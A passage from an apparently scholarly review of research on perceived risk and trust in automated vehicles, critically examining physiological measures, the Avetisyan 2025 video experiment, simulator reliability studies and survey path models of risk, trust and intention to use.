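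Two details make this result less impressive. According to the paper's appendix, participants in the obstacle experiment gave a number for the steering effort they needed. A model of avoidance difficulty should predict that effort well, whether or not difficulty is what makes people feel at risk. He and colleagues also conclude that acceleration matters for perceived risk, but the best-fitting anticipation time for the other vehicle was only 0.01 seconds, so even braking at 8 m/s² would change its expected velocity by just 0.08 m/s. In the merging data, acceleration seems to have contributed very little to the model's predictions.

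### Skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size

Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, and sweat glands respond within seconds when the body prepares for action. Heart rate is harder to interpret because one branch of the nervous system speeds the heart up and another slows it down. Pupils widen with stress and mental effort, but also in the dark, so Stapel and colleagues had to exclude tunnels from their analysis of pupil size.

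Even the direction of a bodily response can vary. Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems (2018), in *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving*, had 40 people ride in a simulated car that approached a slower lorry and started braking only nine metres behind it. Heart rate fell during these encounters, according to Stapel and colleagues, although most stress research finds that it rises. This may be because the heart slows when people watch something intently. A researcher who treated a faster heartbeat as the sign of fear would have wrongly concluded that the participants became calmer.

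Skin conductance changes in a more consistent direction, but for many reasons. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) cites research in which it changed with both trust and mental workload. In *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults’ Autonomic Arousal*, it was higher when an automated car stopped unexpectedly than when people expected the stop, which may just reflect surprise. Facial expressions don't solve the problem either, according to *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*.

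Stapel and colleagues tested these signals on the road. When they averaged over all the moments when drivers signalled risk, skin conductance rose clearly, but heart rate and pupil size did not. All three rose around hard braking. Skin conductance peaked about a second before the strongest deceleration, which suggests a reaction to the danger rather than to the effort of braking. Heart rate rose only afterwards.

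An average can show a clear response even if many individual events show none. In more than half of the risk events, skin conductance did not stand out from its ordinary fluctuations. Stapel and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise risk events from ten seconds of all three signals. It classed 59% of the risk events as risky, but also 36% of the uneventful moments.

With that many false alarms, the network is useless as a monitor. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 moments in a drive feel risky. The network would flag about 29 of them, along with about 345 of the other 950, so only one alarm in 13 would be right. Stapel and colleagues concluded that the signals respond to perceived risk but are not specific enough to identify single events. Some of the errors may come from the thumb sensor, because the network was trained in part on presses that were often late or missing.

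### Blood flow in the brain

The brain-imaging study *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?* used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, in which a headset shines infrared light through the forehead. The amount of light that returns depends on how much oxygen the blood carries. More oxygenated blood in a region usually means the brain cells there are more active.

The analysis covered 18 of the 23 participants, leaving out three who got motion sickness and two whose recordings were noisy. Participants rested for four minutes in a dark, silent simulator, then rode through suburbs and into a busy city centre in heavy rain. Everyone experienced the same events in the same order, ending with a lorry suddenly pulling out of a side road and the automated car swerving into a garden fence.

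Oxygenation rose above its resting level in several areas at the front of the brain, at the entry to the city and during the accident. The median risk rating was 3 out of 7 for the scenario and 5.5 for the accident. The researchers concluded that the method is valid for measuring changes in perceived risk.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers tested brain activity during the accident against the rest periods before and after it, not against the ride through the city. Resting in a dark, silent room differs from watching a lorry approach in many ways besides fear, including how much there is to look at. In one brain area, oxygenated blood was 1.1 standard deviations above the resting level when participants entered the city and 1.4 during the accident. The researchers did not test this small difference. They also did not report whether people with larger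 brain responses gave higher ratings. The same areas are active in attention, decision-making and the control of emotion, so activity there does not show that someone perceived risk.

### When signals and ratings agree or disagree

Suppose a passenger rates the risk of a hard stop 6 out of 7 and her skin conductance jumps. She was probably not answering at random, but she may have been startled without thinking that a crash was likely. If she rates the risk 2 despite the same jump, she may be playing down her fear, or she may have been startled and then noticed that the car had plenty of room. The researcher can't tell which from skin conductance alone, and so can't use it to overrule her answer.

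A high rating without a bodily response is also inconclusive. The passenger may have calmly judged the manoeuvre to be dangerous, or her response may have been too small to detect, as it often was on the road. Bodily signals are even less helpful for the separate parts of the four-part rating. If a car stops for no reason and won't move, a passenger's pulse may rise because she is annoyed, even though she thinks the car is unreliable but perfectly safe.

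Experiments can rule out some of these explanations. Researchers could have a car brake equally hard and equally unexpectedly, in the same light, once with a lorry two metres ahead and once on an empty road. If both the ratings and skin conductance are higher with the lorry, surprise and the force of braking can't explain the difference. Researchers could also warn half the passengers that the car is about to brake. If the warning reduces skin conductance but leaves the ratings unchanged, surprise probably caused at least part of the bodily response.

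## Experiments on perceived risk and trust

Experiments can help explain why people who see more risk in an automated vehicle tend to trust it less, because the researcher can change one thing, such as how well the car drives, and see which ratings change with it. Avetisyan and colleagues tried to change both what people had heard about the dangers of automated vehicles and how well the car performed.

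### The 2025 video experiment

Avetisyan and colleagues recruited 75 licensed drivers by university email and paid them $20 each. Their average age was 25, and most were students or young adults. The researchers excluded five because of problems with the body sensors, which left 42 men and 28 women.

Participants first answered questions about their general trust in automated vehicles and were then randomly assigned to one of three groups. The high-risk group learned that self-driving vehicles had 9.1 accidents per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers, and more injuries per crash. The low-risk group learned that human error causes 94% of serious crashes and that automation could remove it. The control group received no information about risk.

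All three groups then answered ten questions about their trust in automated vehicles before watching the two recorded drives in random order. Right after each drive, they rated their trust in the car, the four parts of risk, and 19 emotions.

The information changed trust before the drives (F = 24.94, p < .001). F compares the differences between groups with those expected by chance, so values near 1 or below give little evidence of an effect. Trust was lowest in the high-risk group, higher in the control group and highest in the low-risk group. The three groups had not differed in general trust beforehand.

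After the drives, the information had little apparent effect on the risk ratings (F = 0.59, p = .555). Errors had a much larger effect, raising the ratings by about 1.4 points (F = 81.28, p < .001). The partial eta squared was .548, so errors accounted for 55% of the variation that remained after excluding stable differences between people and the small effect of the information. The table gives the means on the seven-point scales, with standard deviations in brackets for risk and trust.

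| Drive | Information | Risk | Trust | Hostility | Confidence | Anxiety | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With errors | None | 5.40 (0.83) | 3.39 (0.95) | 3.42 | 2.97 | 4.61 | 3.06 |
| With errors | High risk | 5.22 (1.18) | 3.22 (0.70) | 3.65 | 3.08 | 4.39 | 2.65 |
| With errors | Low risk | 4.99 (1.07) | 3.49 (0.96) | 2.72 | 3.25 | 4.24 | 2.93 |
| Without errors | None | 3.86 (1.42) | 5.18 (0.89) | 1.68 | 5.16 | 3.05 | 2.50 |
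| Without errors | High risk | 3.94 (1.29) | 5.12 (0.61) | 1.80 | 4.95 | 3.02 | 1.85 |
| Without errors | Low risk | 3.66 (1.36) | 5.35 (0.55) | 1.42 | 5.31 | 3.07 | 2.66 |

Errors raised perceived risk slightly more in the control group than in the high-risk group, but the difference could easily be due to chance (F = 0.28, p = .759 for the interaction). Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that information about risk may have reduced the effect of the errors. However, the increase was about as small in the low-risk group, which had heard only reassurance, as in the high-risk group.

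The experiment can't rule out a modest lasting effect of the information. Averaged over both drives, the high-risk group rated risk about 0.25 points higher than the low-risk group. If the groups were equal in size, the published figures imply that the 95% confidence interval for this difference is roughly −0.3 to 0.9 points. The information is therefore unlikely to have had as large an effect as the errors, but an effect of half a point is quite possible.

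Trust fell by about 1.85 points after the drive with errors. Avetisyan and colleagues estimated how much of this drop passed through each group of emotions. Lower ratings in the confidence group, which includes the words "secure" and "grateful", accounted for 47%, anxiety for 18%, hostility for 11% and loneliness for almost nothing. These shares can't be added up because they come from separate models and probably overlap. It is also unclear how feeling confident and secure about a ride differs from trusting the car.

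### What else differed between the two drives

In the drive with errors, the car failed at the construction zone and failed to explain its actions. It also stopped partly across the road and waited for a support vehicle. The other drive took a different route without this disruption and finished sooner than expected. That car was quiet and spacious, and its display and app kept the passenger informed.

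Delay, road works and poor information could all have lowered the ratings, even if participants thought the car's driving was equally competent in both videos. The comparison therefore shows that a bad ride gets worse ratings than a good one, but not which part of the bad ride lowered them.

The paper also prints an "information script" for each drive. The one for the drive with errors includes the phrase "dangerous situations for passengers" and the conclusion that the lack of explanation increases the potential risk. If participants saw this text, they were told the drive was risky shortly before they rated its risk. The procedure mentions only the videos, so they may not have seen it.

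*Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025) asked people online to rate real-world clips that either stopped 0.4 seconds before a minor accident or included it. The average riskiness rating was 4.01 for the shortened clips and 4.61 for the full ones. Because both versions came from the same footage, differences in route or comfort can't explain this increase. The ratings depended more on how dangerous people thought an accident would be than on how possible they thought it was.

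### Heart rate and skin response

Average heart rate was higher during the drive with errors (F = 5.83, p = .019), but skin response did not differ significantly (F = 0.51, p = .479). The information people had received had no significant effect on either measure. As in other studies of heart rate, the increase was not necessarily caused by fear.

Avetisyan and colleagues then divided each drive into ten-second segments and compared the high-risk and low-risk groups in each. When the car's navigation errors began, heart rate fell in the high-risk group and rose in the low-risk group. Later, when the car displayed incorrect information, heart rate rose in the low-risk group, which the researchers interpret as "a momentary breach of trust".

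There are several reasons to doubt this interpretation. The drive with errors had more than 80 segments, so about four comparisons should reach p < .05 by chance, and neighbouring segments are likely to reach it together. The paper also reports that skin response was higher in the low-risk group in most segments of this drive, which is hard to reconcile with finding no significant difference in the averages. Above all, nobody asked participants about trust during the drives. The researchers also explain heart rate in ways that could fit almost any pattern. In the drive without errors, they attribute a falling heart rate in the high-risk group to growing trust, and a higher heart rate in the low-risk group to traffic that was busier than expected.

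### Did perceived risk predict trust?

Avetisyan and colleagues conclude that risk perception did not significantly predict trust (coefficient −0.04, p = .745). But their "risk perception" predictor was the information group to which they had assigned each person. A participant in the low-risk group who rated the risk of both drives 7 would still have counted as low risk. The analysis therefore tested whether a short briefing had a lasting effect on trust, not whether people who saw more risk trusted the car less.

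The briefing may not have changed perceived risk. The researchers checked its effect by measuring trust, and they report no risk rating between the briefing and the drives. An earlier study from the same group, *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles* (2022), used much of the same text to create "low trust" and "high trust" conditions. It credited the injury rates to a 2022 page by Carsurance, so the figures were at least three years old when the 2025 paper came out. Participants may have reasoned that the cars had improved since then.

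Another problem is that the statistical model adjusts for people's trust just before the drives, which the information had already changed. The model therefore removes any effect the information had through that earlier trust. This probably matters little, since average trust after the drives differed by only about 0.25 points between the high-risk and low-risk groups. The paper also describes the effect of earlier trust as positive but prints a negative coefficient (−0.249), so either the description or the coefficient must be wrong.

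The existing data could answer the question about the ratings themselves. The researchers would need to put each person's own risk ratings into the model:

trust after a drive = person's usual level + *b* × errors + *c* × (risk rating − person's mean risk rating) + *d* × person's mean risk rating + random error

Here *d* shows whether people who generally see more risk also trust the car less. The coefficient *c* compares each person's two drives and shows whether those whose risk ratings rose most after the errors also lost the most trust. Suppose one participant's risk rating rises by 3 points and her trust falls by 3, while another's risk rating stays the same and his trust falls by 1. If the rest of the sample followed the same pattern, *c* would be about −0.7. If everyone lost the same amount of trust, however much their risk ratings rose, *c* would be zero.

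Before running this analysis, the researchers should remove the item about risk from the trust scale. Even then, a clearly negative *c* would not show that perceived risk lowers trust, since people gave both ratings at the same time.

### Unreliable cars and risky roads

The drives in the 2025 experiment differed in both the car's behaviour and the road. Other researchers have varied the two separately. In the first of the two studies in *No Risk No Trust*, participants judged the risk of driving scenarios by the type of traffic and by whether vehicles behaved abnormally. In the second, Li and colleagues varied how risky the driving situation was and what people were told about the automation's reliability. People reported the most trust and the least relational risk (the risk of relying on the automation) when the situation was low-risk and they had been told the system was highly reliable.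 Both the situation and the information were favourable in that condition, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from the information alone.

Information may have mattered more in this study because it described the system people were about to use. The 2025 briefing was about self-driving vehicles in general, and participants then watched how one car performed.

A University of Michigan study varied the reliability that participants experienced. *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Petersen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes its design and first results. Participants supervised a simulated car while searching a touchscreen for a Q among Os. The car kept its lane and speed but could not steer around stopped vehicles, so a spoken alarm told drivers when to take over. They earned a point for each Q they found and lost 25 points for each collision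 or emergency stop.

Each participant completed four drives of about ten minutes, with ten stopped vehicles in each. The alarms were either always right or right 70% of the time, and the road was either clear or foggy. The researchers called unreliable alarms "internal risk" and fog "external risk", which roughly correspond to relational and situational risk.

The first results covered 27 of the 36 people recruited. Trust was lower when the alarms were unreliable, but fog made little difference. The final analysis, *How internal and external risks affect the relationships* (Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), covered 37 drivers and found the same. Trust also grew over time if the system was reliable.

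Drivers who trusted the system relied on it more. They did better at the letter task, especially when the alarms were reliable, and they monitored the driving less, although fog weakened the link between trust and monitoring. A driver might therefore trust the car as much in fog as on a clear road but still watch the road more closely in fog. This fits the view that situational risk affects how people use automation more than how much they trust it.

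The Michigan study is weaker evidence about perceived risk because Petersen and colleagues asked about it after each drive but reported only the trust scores. We therefore don't know whether the fog felt dangerous. It may not have, since the car would brake by itself before hitting anything, and the alarm sounded about a second before a stopped vehicle came into view in the fog. The trust questions also covered how predictable the system was and whether it responded the same way in similar circumstances, so lower scores after false alarms partly show that people noticed the false alarms.

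Weather also seems to have had little effect on trust in another simulator experiment. *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019) compared rain with sunshine and gave drivers different patterns of correct, missing and false alarms. *Information vs situation*, which probably summarises the same study, reports that missing alarms significantly affected trust but weather did not.

*Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) found that people trusted a self-driving car less on risky trips, which involved dense traffic or high speeds, whether or not the car worked. In the study, 138 people read eight short stories that varied whether the car worked, how risky the trip was and whether the car's owner had a physical impairment. A failure lowered trust on risky trips but had no significant effect on low-risk ones.

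One explanation is that people care about unreliability mainly when it could hurt someone, but the failures themselves may also have differed. In one high-risk story, the car drives through a road closure on the way to an interstate highway and hits some cones, and a woman with a broken foot has to phone her husband. Rovira and colleagues used only one story for each combination, so details like these could explain some of the difference. People also judged stories about other people's trips, which may be why the trip's risk mattered more than fog or rain did in the simulators.

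### Experiments from 2024 to 2026

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 video experiment. The closest recent study is *How Can I Trust You?* (December 2025). Its 40 participants used Level 3 automation in a driving simulator and could watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove. The first drive was in sunshine with a reliable system, and the second was meant to be riskier.

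| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Mean trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of time looking at the tablet | 42% | 27% |

These results do not necessarily contradict the Michigan finding that fog did not affect trust. The high-risk drive combined heavy rain with four slight swerves towards the lane marking and a threat to withhold half of the participants' pay if they drove badly. The swerves made the car less reliable, so this drive changed internal and external risk together, and the swerves alone might explain the loss of trust. All participants did the low-risk drive first, which the researchers argue worked against their hypothesis because trust usually grows with use. They did not report a rating of perceived risk.

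In a third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by about a third after a failure, whether the failure came early or late in the drive. In the group with early failures, trust then recovered fully. The 2025 video experiment measured trust only once per drive, so the 1.85-point drop it found may also have been brief.

In *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025), each participant completed 16 simulator trials with a system that was right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. Higher reliability increased trust but reduced people's awareness of what was happening on the road. People trusted the system more after false alarms than after it failed to warn them of a hazard.

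*Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) reported results similar to those of the 2025 video experiment. It compared high-risk and low-risk groups, each of which experienced drives with and without an automation error. The error affected trust (F = 13.70, p < .001), but perceived risk ratings did not differ significantly between conditions. If those conditions include the drives with and without the error, an error can change trust without a detectable change in perceived risk.

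Trust in a reliable system can make drivers slow to intervene when it fails. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) found that trust in a reliable system rose slightly over the first few drives and then levelled off. When the system failed at the end of the last drive, 86% of participants intervened only after passing the speed limit sign, and two hit an obstacle. Researchers who measured only trust would judge the earlier drives a success.

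### Reliability as a common cause

The experiments leave little doubt that unreliable automation lowers trust. The effect appears with videos, simulators and, on risky trips, written stories, and with problems ranging from false alarms to swerving. The evidence that unreliability raises perceived risk is weaker. It comes mainly from Avetisyan and colleagues, who compared two drives that differed in many ways, and from Li and colleagues, who varied what people were told about reliability.

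Unreliability could lower trust by making the car seem dangerous, but it can probably also lower trust directly. In the Michigan study, a false alarm interrupted the letter task without making a crash much more likely, and drivers still lost trust. Danger may matter too, since people trusted a system less after it missed a hazard than after it gave a false alarm. None of these experiments measured how much of reliability's effect on trust is due to perceived risk.

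A common cause is enough to produce a correlation between perceived risk and trust. In the 2025 video experiment, the published means and standard deviations imply that combining the two drives would have produced a correlation of about −0.38 even if risk and trust had been unrelated among people watching the same drive. Survey respondents have also ridden in or heard about cars that vary in reliability, but the researcher usually has no record of which ones.

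## Survey models of risk, trust and intention to use

Most experiments on automated vehicles are small, while a survey can reach thousands of people and measure many beliefs at once, including whether they would use the vehicle. But survey researchers don't manipulate any variables, so they have to infer from correlations how risk, trust and intention affect one another. Most use a structural equation model, which estimates constructs such as trust from questionnaire items and estimates the links between those constructs at the same time.

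### From answers to path coefficients

The measurement part of the model is a factor analysis of the items, and the structural part consists of equations that link the constructs. If risk affects trust, and trust affects intention to use the vehicle, the equations are

trust = *a* × risk + other influences

intention = *b* × trust + other influences

A computer adjusts the path coefficients, *a* and *b*, until the correlations implied by the equations are as close as possible to those in the data. Researchers usually standardise the coefficients, which puts every construct in units of its own standard deviation.

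Suppose *a* is −0.5 and *b* is 0.6. People whose perceived risk is one standard deviation above average then have trust half a standard deviation below average. To find the difference in intention, one multiplies the two paths:

indirect effect = −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.30

In the survey by Kenesei and colleagues, answers to the intention items had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points on a seven-point scale, so a standardized effect of −0.30 would be a drop of about half a point.

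This pattern, in which risk is related to intention through trust, is called mediation. Risk may also have a direct path to intention. In the example, risk and trust correlate at −0.5, trust and intention at 0.6, and risk and intention at −0.30. The indirect effect fully explains the correlation between risk and intention, so researchers call this full mediation. If risk and intention correlated at −0.45 instead, the best-fitting model would have a direct path of −0.20 and an indirect effect of −0.25, which researchers call partial mediation.

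Path coefficients are often larger than the correlations between people's average scores, because the model corrects for random error in the answers:

correlation between constructs = correlation between scores / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

In the survey of Level 2 drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues, scores for perceived safety and trust correlated at 0.45, or about 0.60 when corrected for measurement error using the scales' alphas of 0.81 and 0.70. A path coefficient from one study should therefore not be compared with an uncorrected correlation from another.

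### Safety, privacy and four other risks

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2019) expected perceived safety and privacy risks to lower people's initial trust in Level 3 vehicles, which is their trust before using one. They expected greater trust to improve people's attitude towards the vehicles, and a better attitude to raise their intention to use them. In a survey of 216 people, trust was the most important influence on attitude, and perceived safety risk lowered acceptance by reducing trust.

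Later papers disagree about whether the 2019 study, *The roles of initial trust and perceived risk in public's acceptance*, found an effect of privacy risk. Yin, Cherchi and colleagues, in *The roles of perceived personal safety and perceived vehicle safety*, write that both safety and privacy risk affected intention through trust. Abbasi and colleagues also list the study among those that found a negative relationship between privacy concerns and intention. But the study's abstract presents both effects as hypotheses, and its results and the paper's highlights name only safety risk. *Behavioral acceptance of automated vehicles* summarises the study the same way. The study is therefore evidence that safety risk matters for trust, but not that privacy risk does.

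It isn't strong evidence that privacy is irrelevant either. With 216 people, even an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.13, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

Abbasi and colleagues surveyed 723 people in Tehran, a sample large enough to detect smaller effects. They first estimated how each of their six facets of risk related to intention to use a shared automated vehicle, then added trust to the model.

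| Facet | Path to intention, without trust in the model | Path to intention, with trust in the model | Path to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | −0.520 | −0.385 | −0.329 |
| Performance | −0.292 | −0.038 | −0.889 |
| Time | −0.205 | −0.143 | −0.183 |
| Physical | −0.111 | −0.052 | −0.152 |
| Security (misuse of data) | −0.086 | −0.038 | −0.123 |
| Financial | −0.077 | −0.040 | −0.106 |

All six facets of risk were negatively related to intention to use, and together they explained 66% of its variation. The path coefficient from trust to intention was 0.470. Abbasi and colleagues concluded that trust partly mediated the effects of social and time risk and fully mediated those of the other four.

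"Full mediation" is misleading for three of those four facets. Abbasi and colleagues used the term when a facet's direct path was no longer significant at the 5% level after they added trust. The direct paths for physical, security and financial risk fell by only about half, but they were small to begin with, so what remained could not be distinguished from zero. Only the direct path for performance risk nearly disappeared.

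The direct and indirect effects of performance risk should add up to roughly its effect in the model without trust, but they don't. They come to −0.038 + (−0.889 × 0.470), or −0.46, whereas the table has −0.29. For the other five facets, the two figures agree to within 0.03. If the coefficients are standardised, performance and social risk together would also explain about 130% of the variation in trust, which is impossible. The −0.889 may be a misprint or on a different scale.

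Performance risk probably has the closest link to trust, since its direct path shrank the most when trust was added to the model. Part of this link comes from overlapping wording. One performance item is about whether the vehicle's safe performance is guaranteed, and one of the two trust items is about whether it would be safe and reliable in severe weather.

### Car owners and taxi passengers

Nordhoff and colleagues surveyed people who already drove partially automated cars, so they could ask how often respondents used the automation. They recruited through Tesla charging stations and owners' clubs, online forums and Toyota's European staff. Of the 1,137 people whose answers they kept, 80% were men.

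The path from perceived safety to trust was 0.69 and the path from trust to reported use was 0.21, giving an indirect effect of safety on use of about 0.14. The direct path from safety to use was close to zero (−0.07). Drivers who felt safer reported using the automation somewhat more, apparently because they trusted it more.

The path from trust to use depends heavily on what else is in the model. It was 0.69 in a simpler version with only safety and trust as predictors, and fell to 0.21 when Nordhoff and colleagues added three more, including how useful and pleasant drivers found the automation and how well the car kept them engaged in driving. People who trust their car also tend to find it useful, so trust and usefulness explain some of the same differences in use, and neither coefficient is the definitive effect of trust.

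Yin and colleagues asked 509 people in Newcastle and 544 in Toronto to choose between an automated taxi and one with a driver. Each person made eight choices between taxis that differed in fare, waiting time, journey time, customer ratings and other attributes. The researchers also measured perceived vehicle safety, which concerns malfunctions and traffic, and perceived personal safety, which concerns crime in a taxi without a driver.

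| Path | Newcastle | Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle safety to trust | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Personal safety to trust | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Trust to choice of automated taxi | 2.19 | 2.12 |

Unlike the other two rows, the last row gives the change in the log odds, so in Newcastle one extra unit of trust multiplied the odds of choosing the automated taxi by e^2.19, or about nine. A unit is roughly one step on a five-point item about trust in the authorities and the taxi company. Such trust is broader than trust in the car and may partly reflect political views.

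When Yin and colleagues allowed both kinds of safety to affect choices directly as well as through trust, the direct effects were not significant. This result resembles Nordhoff and colleagues', though one study was about imagined taxi rides and the other about people's own cars.

### When trust comes before risk

Kenesei and colleagues instead placed trust before perceived risk. In their model, people who expect an automated vehicle to be useful, easy to use and well supported come to trust it, trust lowers perceived risk, and lower perceived risk raises intention to use it. The path coefficient was −0.779 from trust to perceived risk and −0.098 from perceived risk to intention. Half of their 938 Hungarian respondents were 21 or younger.

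In Kenesei and colleagues' model, roughly a tenth of the estimated effect of expected usefulness on intention to use passed through trust and perceived risk. The direct path was 0.571, and the path through trust and risk was 0.883 × −0.779 × −0.098, or about 0.07. These estimates suggest that the role of trust and risk in acceptance is much smaller than the central role that Kenesei and colleagues conclude they play.

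The role of trust looks small partly because the model has no direct path from trust to intention. Kenesei and colleagues report that trust correlates much more strongly with intention (0.83) than risk does (−0.64), and that trust and risk correlate at −0.73. If trust affected intention only by lowering risk, and nothing else connected them, trust and intention would correlate at only 0.47 (−0.73 × −0.64). In the full model, the direct paths from usefulness and support to intention account for the rest of the correlation. Those beliefs are almost inseparable from trust in this survey, as the model explained 95% of the variation in trust.

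Correlations can thus count against some arrangements, but several others fit equally well. Take the three correlations from the earlier example: −0.5 between risk and trust, 0.6 between trust and intention, and −0.30 between risk and intention. All of these models reproduce them exactly:

- Risk lowers trust, and trust raises intention.
- Trust lowers risk and separately raises intention.
- Intention raises trust, and trust lowers risk.

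The third is plausible because a person who has already decided to buy an automated car may talk herself into trusting it. A larger sample would not help, because it would only estimate the same three correlations more precisely.

Researchers sometimes compare the two orders anyway. Yin and colleagues also tried a model in which trust influenced both kinds of perceived safety, and personal safety was no longer significant. This makes the reversed model less useful for explaining the role of personal safety, but trust could still affect how safe people think the car is.

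The estimates will also be biased if something unmeasured influences both trust and intention. Suppose a liking for new technology raises trust, with a path of 0.5, and intention, with a path of 0.4. This alone produces a correlation of 0.2 between trust and intention. If the questionnaire doesn't measure this liking, a true path of 0.4 from trust to intention will be estimated as 0.6, and the indirect effect of risk through trust as −0.30 instead of −0.20.

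Surveying the same people several times would help show whether perceived risk affects trust or only follows from it. If perceived risk in March predicts a fall in trust by June among people who had equal trust in March, perceived risk probably didn't just follow from trust. Even then, something else in between, such as a widely reported crash, may have changed both.

Perceived risk may also act as a moderator, a variable that changes the strength of another relationship. *Factors Influencing Consumer Willingness to Use AI-Driven Autonomous Taxis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treated it this way in a Chinese-language survey of 427 people. Those who found automated taxis useful and easy to use were more willing to use them, but this relationship was weaker among people who saw more risk. For example, someone may agree that a driverless taxi would save her an hour a day but still not want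 to use one because she thinks it might kill her. A model that contains only a path from risk to trust would miss this effect.

### Predicting trust and intention with and without risk

Researchers can avoid the question of causal order by testing only how well some answers predict others. *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles* used machine learning to classify 1,457 young adults, mostly American university students, as having high or low trust. The models used 130 pieces of information about each person, including personality, driving style and views on specific risks and benefits. The researchers then repeated the analysis with only the risk and benefit answers, and again without them.

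| Information used | Correctly sorted |
|---|---|
| Everything | 85.8% |
| Risks and benefits only | 84.6% |
| Everything except risks and benefits | 73.8% |

Guessing would predict a person's trust correctly 50% of the time. Once we know how a person sees the risks and benefits, the rest of the questionnaire adds almost nothing to the prediction. The best predictor was a rating of the overall balance between risk and benefit. The next four were beliefs about whether automated vehicles would reduce accidents, be easy to use, make driving more fun and take away control.

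The results don't show how much of this is due to risk, because the researchers removed risks and benefits together. The trust score also includes two items about danger, which answers about risk would predict even if perceived risk had no effect on trust. The best machine learning method was only about two percentage points more accurate than logistic regression, a much older and simpler technique.

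*Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026), the largest of the recent surveys, analysed answers from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries about Level 3 cars but did not measure risk or trust. Its model explained 82.7% of the variation in intention to use these cars from expected usefulness, encouragement from other people, enjoyment, ease of use, available support, and a few facts about the respondent. Kenesei and colleagues' model, which includes risk and trust, explained 84.1%.

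The two surveys differ in too many ways for the small gap between them to show that measuring risk is a waste of time. The 82.7% is also less impressive than it looks, because the questionnaire barely distinguished between thinking the car would be useful and intending to use it (expected usefulness and intention had a heterotrait-monotrait ratio of 0.97). The paper suggests that several of its constructs may partly reflect one broad liking for the technology. A person who thinks the cars are dangerous will probably also rate them as less useful and enjoyable. If so, the model already includes some of her perceived risk through those ratings.

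The model also did worse on people whose answers the researchers had held back. For single intention items, its squared error was about half that of guessing the average answer. An ordinary linear model made slightly smaller errors, so the elaborate path structure did not improve prediction.

To find out what a risk measure adds, researchers would need to put risk items in such a survey, fit the model with and without them, and compare the prediction errors on held-out respondents. If the errors barely changed, risk items would not be worth including just to forecast intention, though they could still be useful for deciding what to change about the car.

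### Results pooled across studies

*What drives people to use automated vehicles?*, a meta-analysis of 36 studies, averaged each correlation, such as the one between risk and trust, over all the studies that measured it, and then fitted structural equation models to the averages. Trust contributed most to acceptance, followed by usefulness and perceived risk, and ease of use contributed least.

Gopinath and Narayanamurthy pooled 65 studies with 37,076 participants. They list trust and safety among the critical influences on intention, along with usefulness, attitude, enjoyment and social influence. A third meta-analysis, *Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles*, also found that people with more trust had stronger intentions. Surprisingly, people who knew more about automated vehicles had weaker intentions to use them. If knowledge weakens intention, information campaigns could backfire,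 but people with doubts may simply have read more.

The link between trust and intention therefore appears in more than one questionnaire and country. However, pooling results can't show whether trust or intention comes first, and an average for "perceived risk" may combine several different risks.

### Which risks matter most

| Study | Respondents | Vehicle | Risk measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
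| Zhang and colleagues | 216 drivers | Level 3 | Safety and privacy risk | Safety risk lowered trust |
| Nordhoff and colleagues | 1,137 drivers, mostly men | Level 2, own car | Perceived safety | Safety to trust 0.69, trust to reported use 0.21 |
| Abbasi and colleagues | 723 adults in Tehran | Shared, driverless | Six facets | Social risk most closely related to intention (−0.52), financial least (−0.08) |
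| Yin and colleagues | 509 in Newcastle, 544 in Toronto | Automated taxi | Vehicle and personal safety | Vehicle safety more closely related to trust |
| Kenesei and colleagues | 938 Hungarians | Level 5 | Four items on performance risk | Trust to risk −0.78, risk to intention −0.10 |
| Liu and colleagues | 427, surveyed in Chinese | Automated taxi | Overall risk | Risk weakened the link between usefulness and intention |
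| *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles* | 1,457 young adults, mostly US students | Driverless | Separate concerns | Risks and benefits alone predicted trust almost as well as everything together |
| *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* | 18,603 drivers in 17 countries | Level 3 | None | Model explained 83% of the variation in intention |

Doubts about whether the car will drive safely seem to matter more for trust than fear of other people. Yin and colleagues found this in both cities. Abbasi and colleagues' results also suggest it, since "physical risk" in Tehran, like "personal safety" in Newcastle, was about harm from other people.

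Privacy is a weak predictor of trust and intention to use wherever researchers measured it alongside safety or performance. The 2019 study reported no effect of privacy on trust, and in the Tehran study its path coefficient to intention was only −0.086. Among the young adults, worry about hacking was the 19th most important predictor of trust, and worry about sharing data was not in the top 20. People may care about privacy without basing their trust in a car on it.

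The evidence on social risk is harder to interpret. Social risk had the largest coefficient in Tehran, but one of its two items is about whether the respondent's family wants her to use the service. This is close to the reverse of what other surveys measure as social influence. In the 17-country survey, social influence had the largest total effect on intention, at 0.825 including indirect paths. In Hungary its direct path to intention was only 0.028, even though the two correlated at 0.69. Hungarians whose friends approved of automated vehicles also expected the vehicles to be useful and well supported, and those beliefs accounted for the association with intention in the model. The results may therefore differ as much because of the models as because of the countries.

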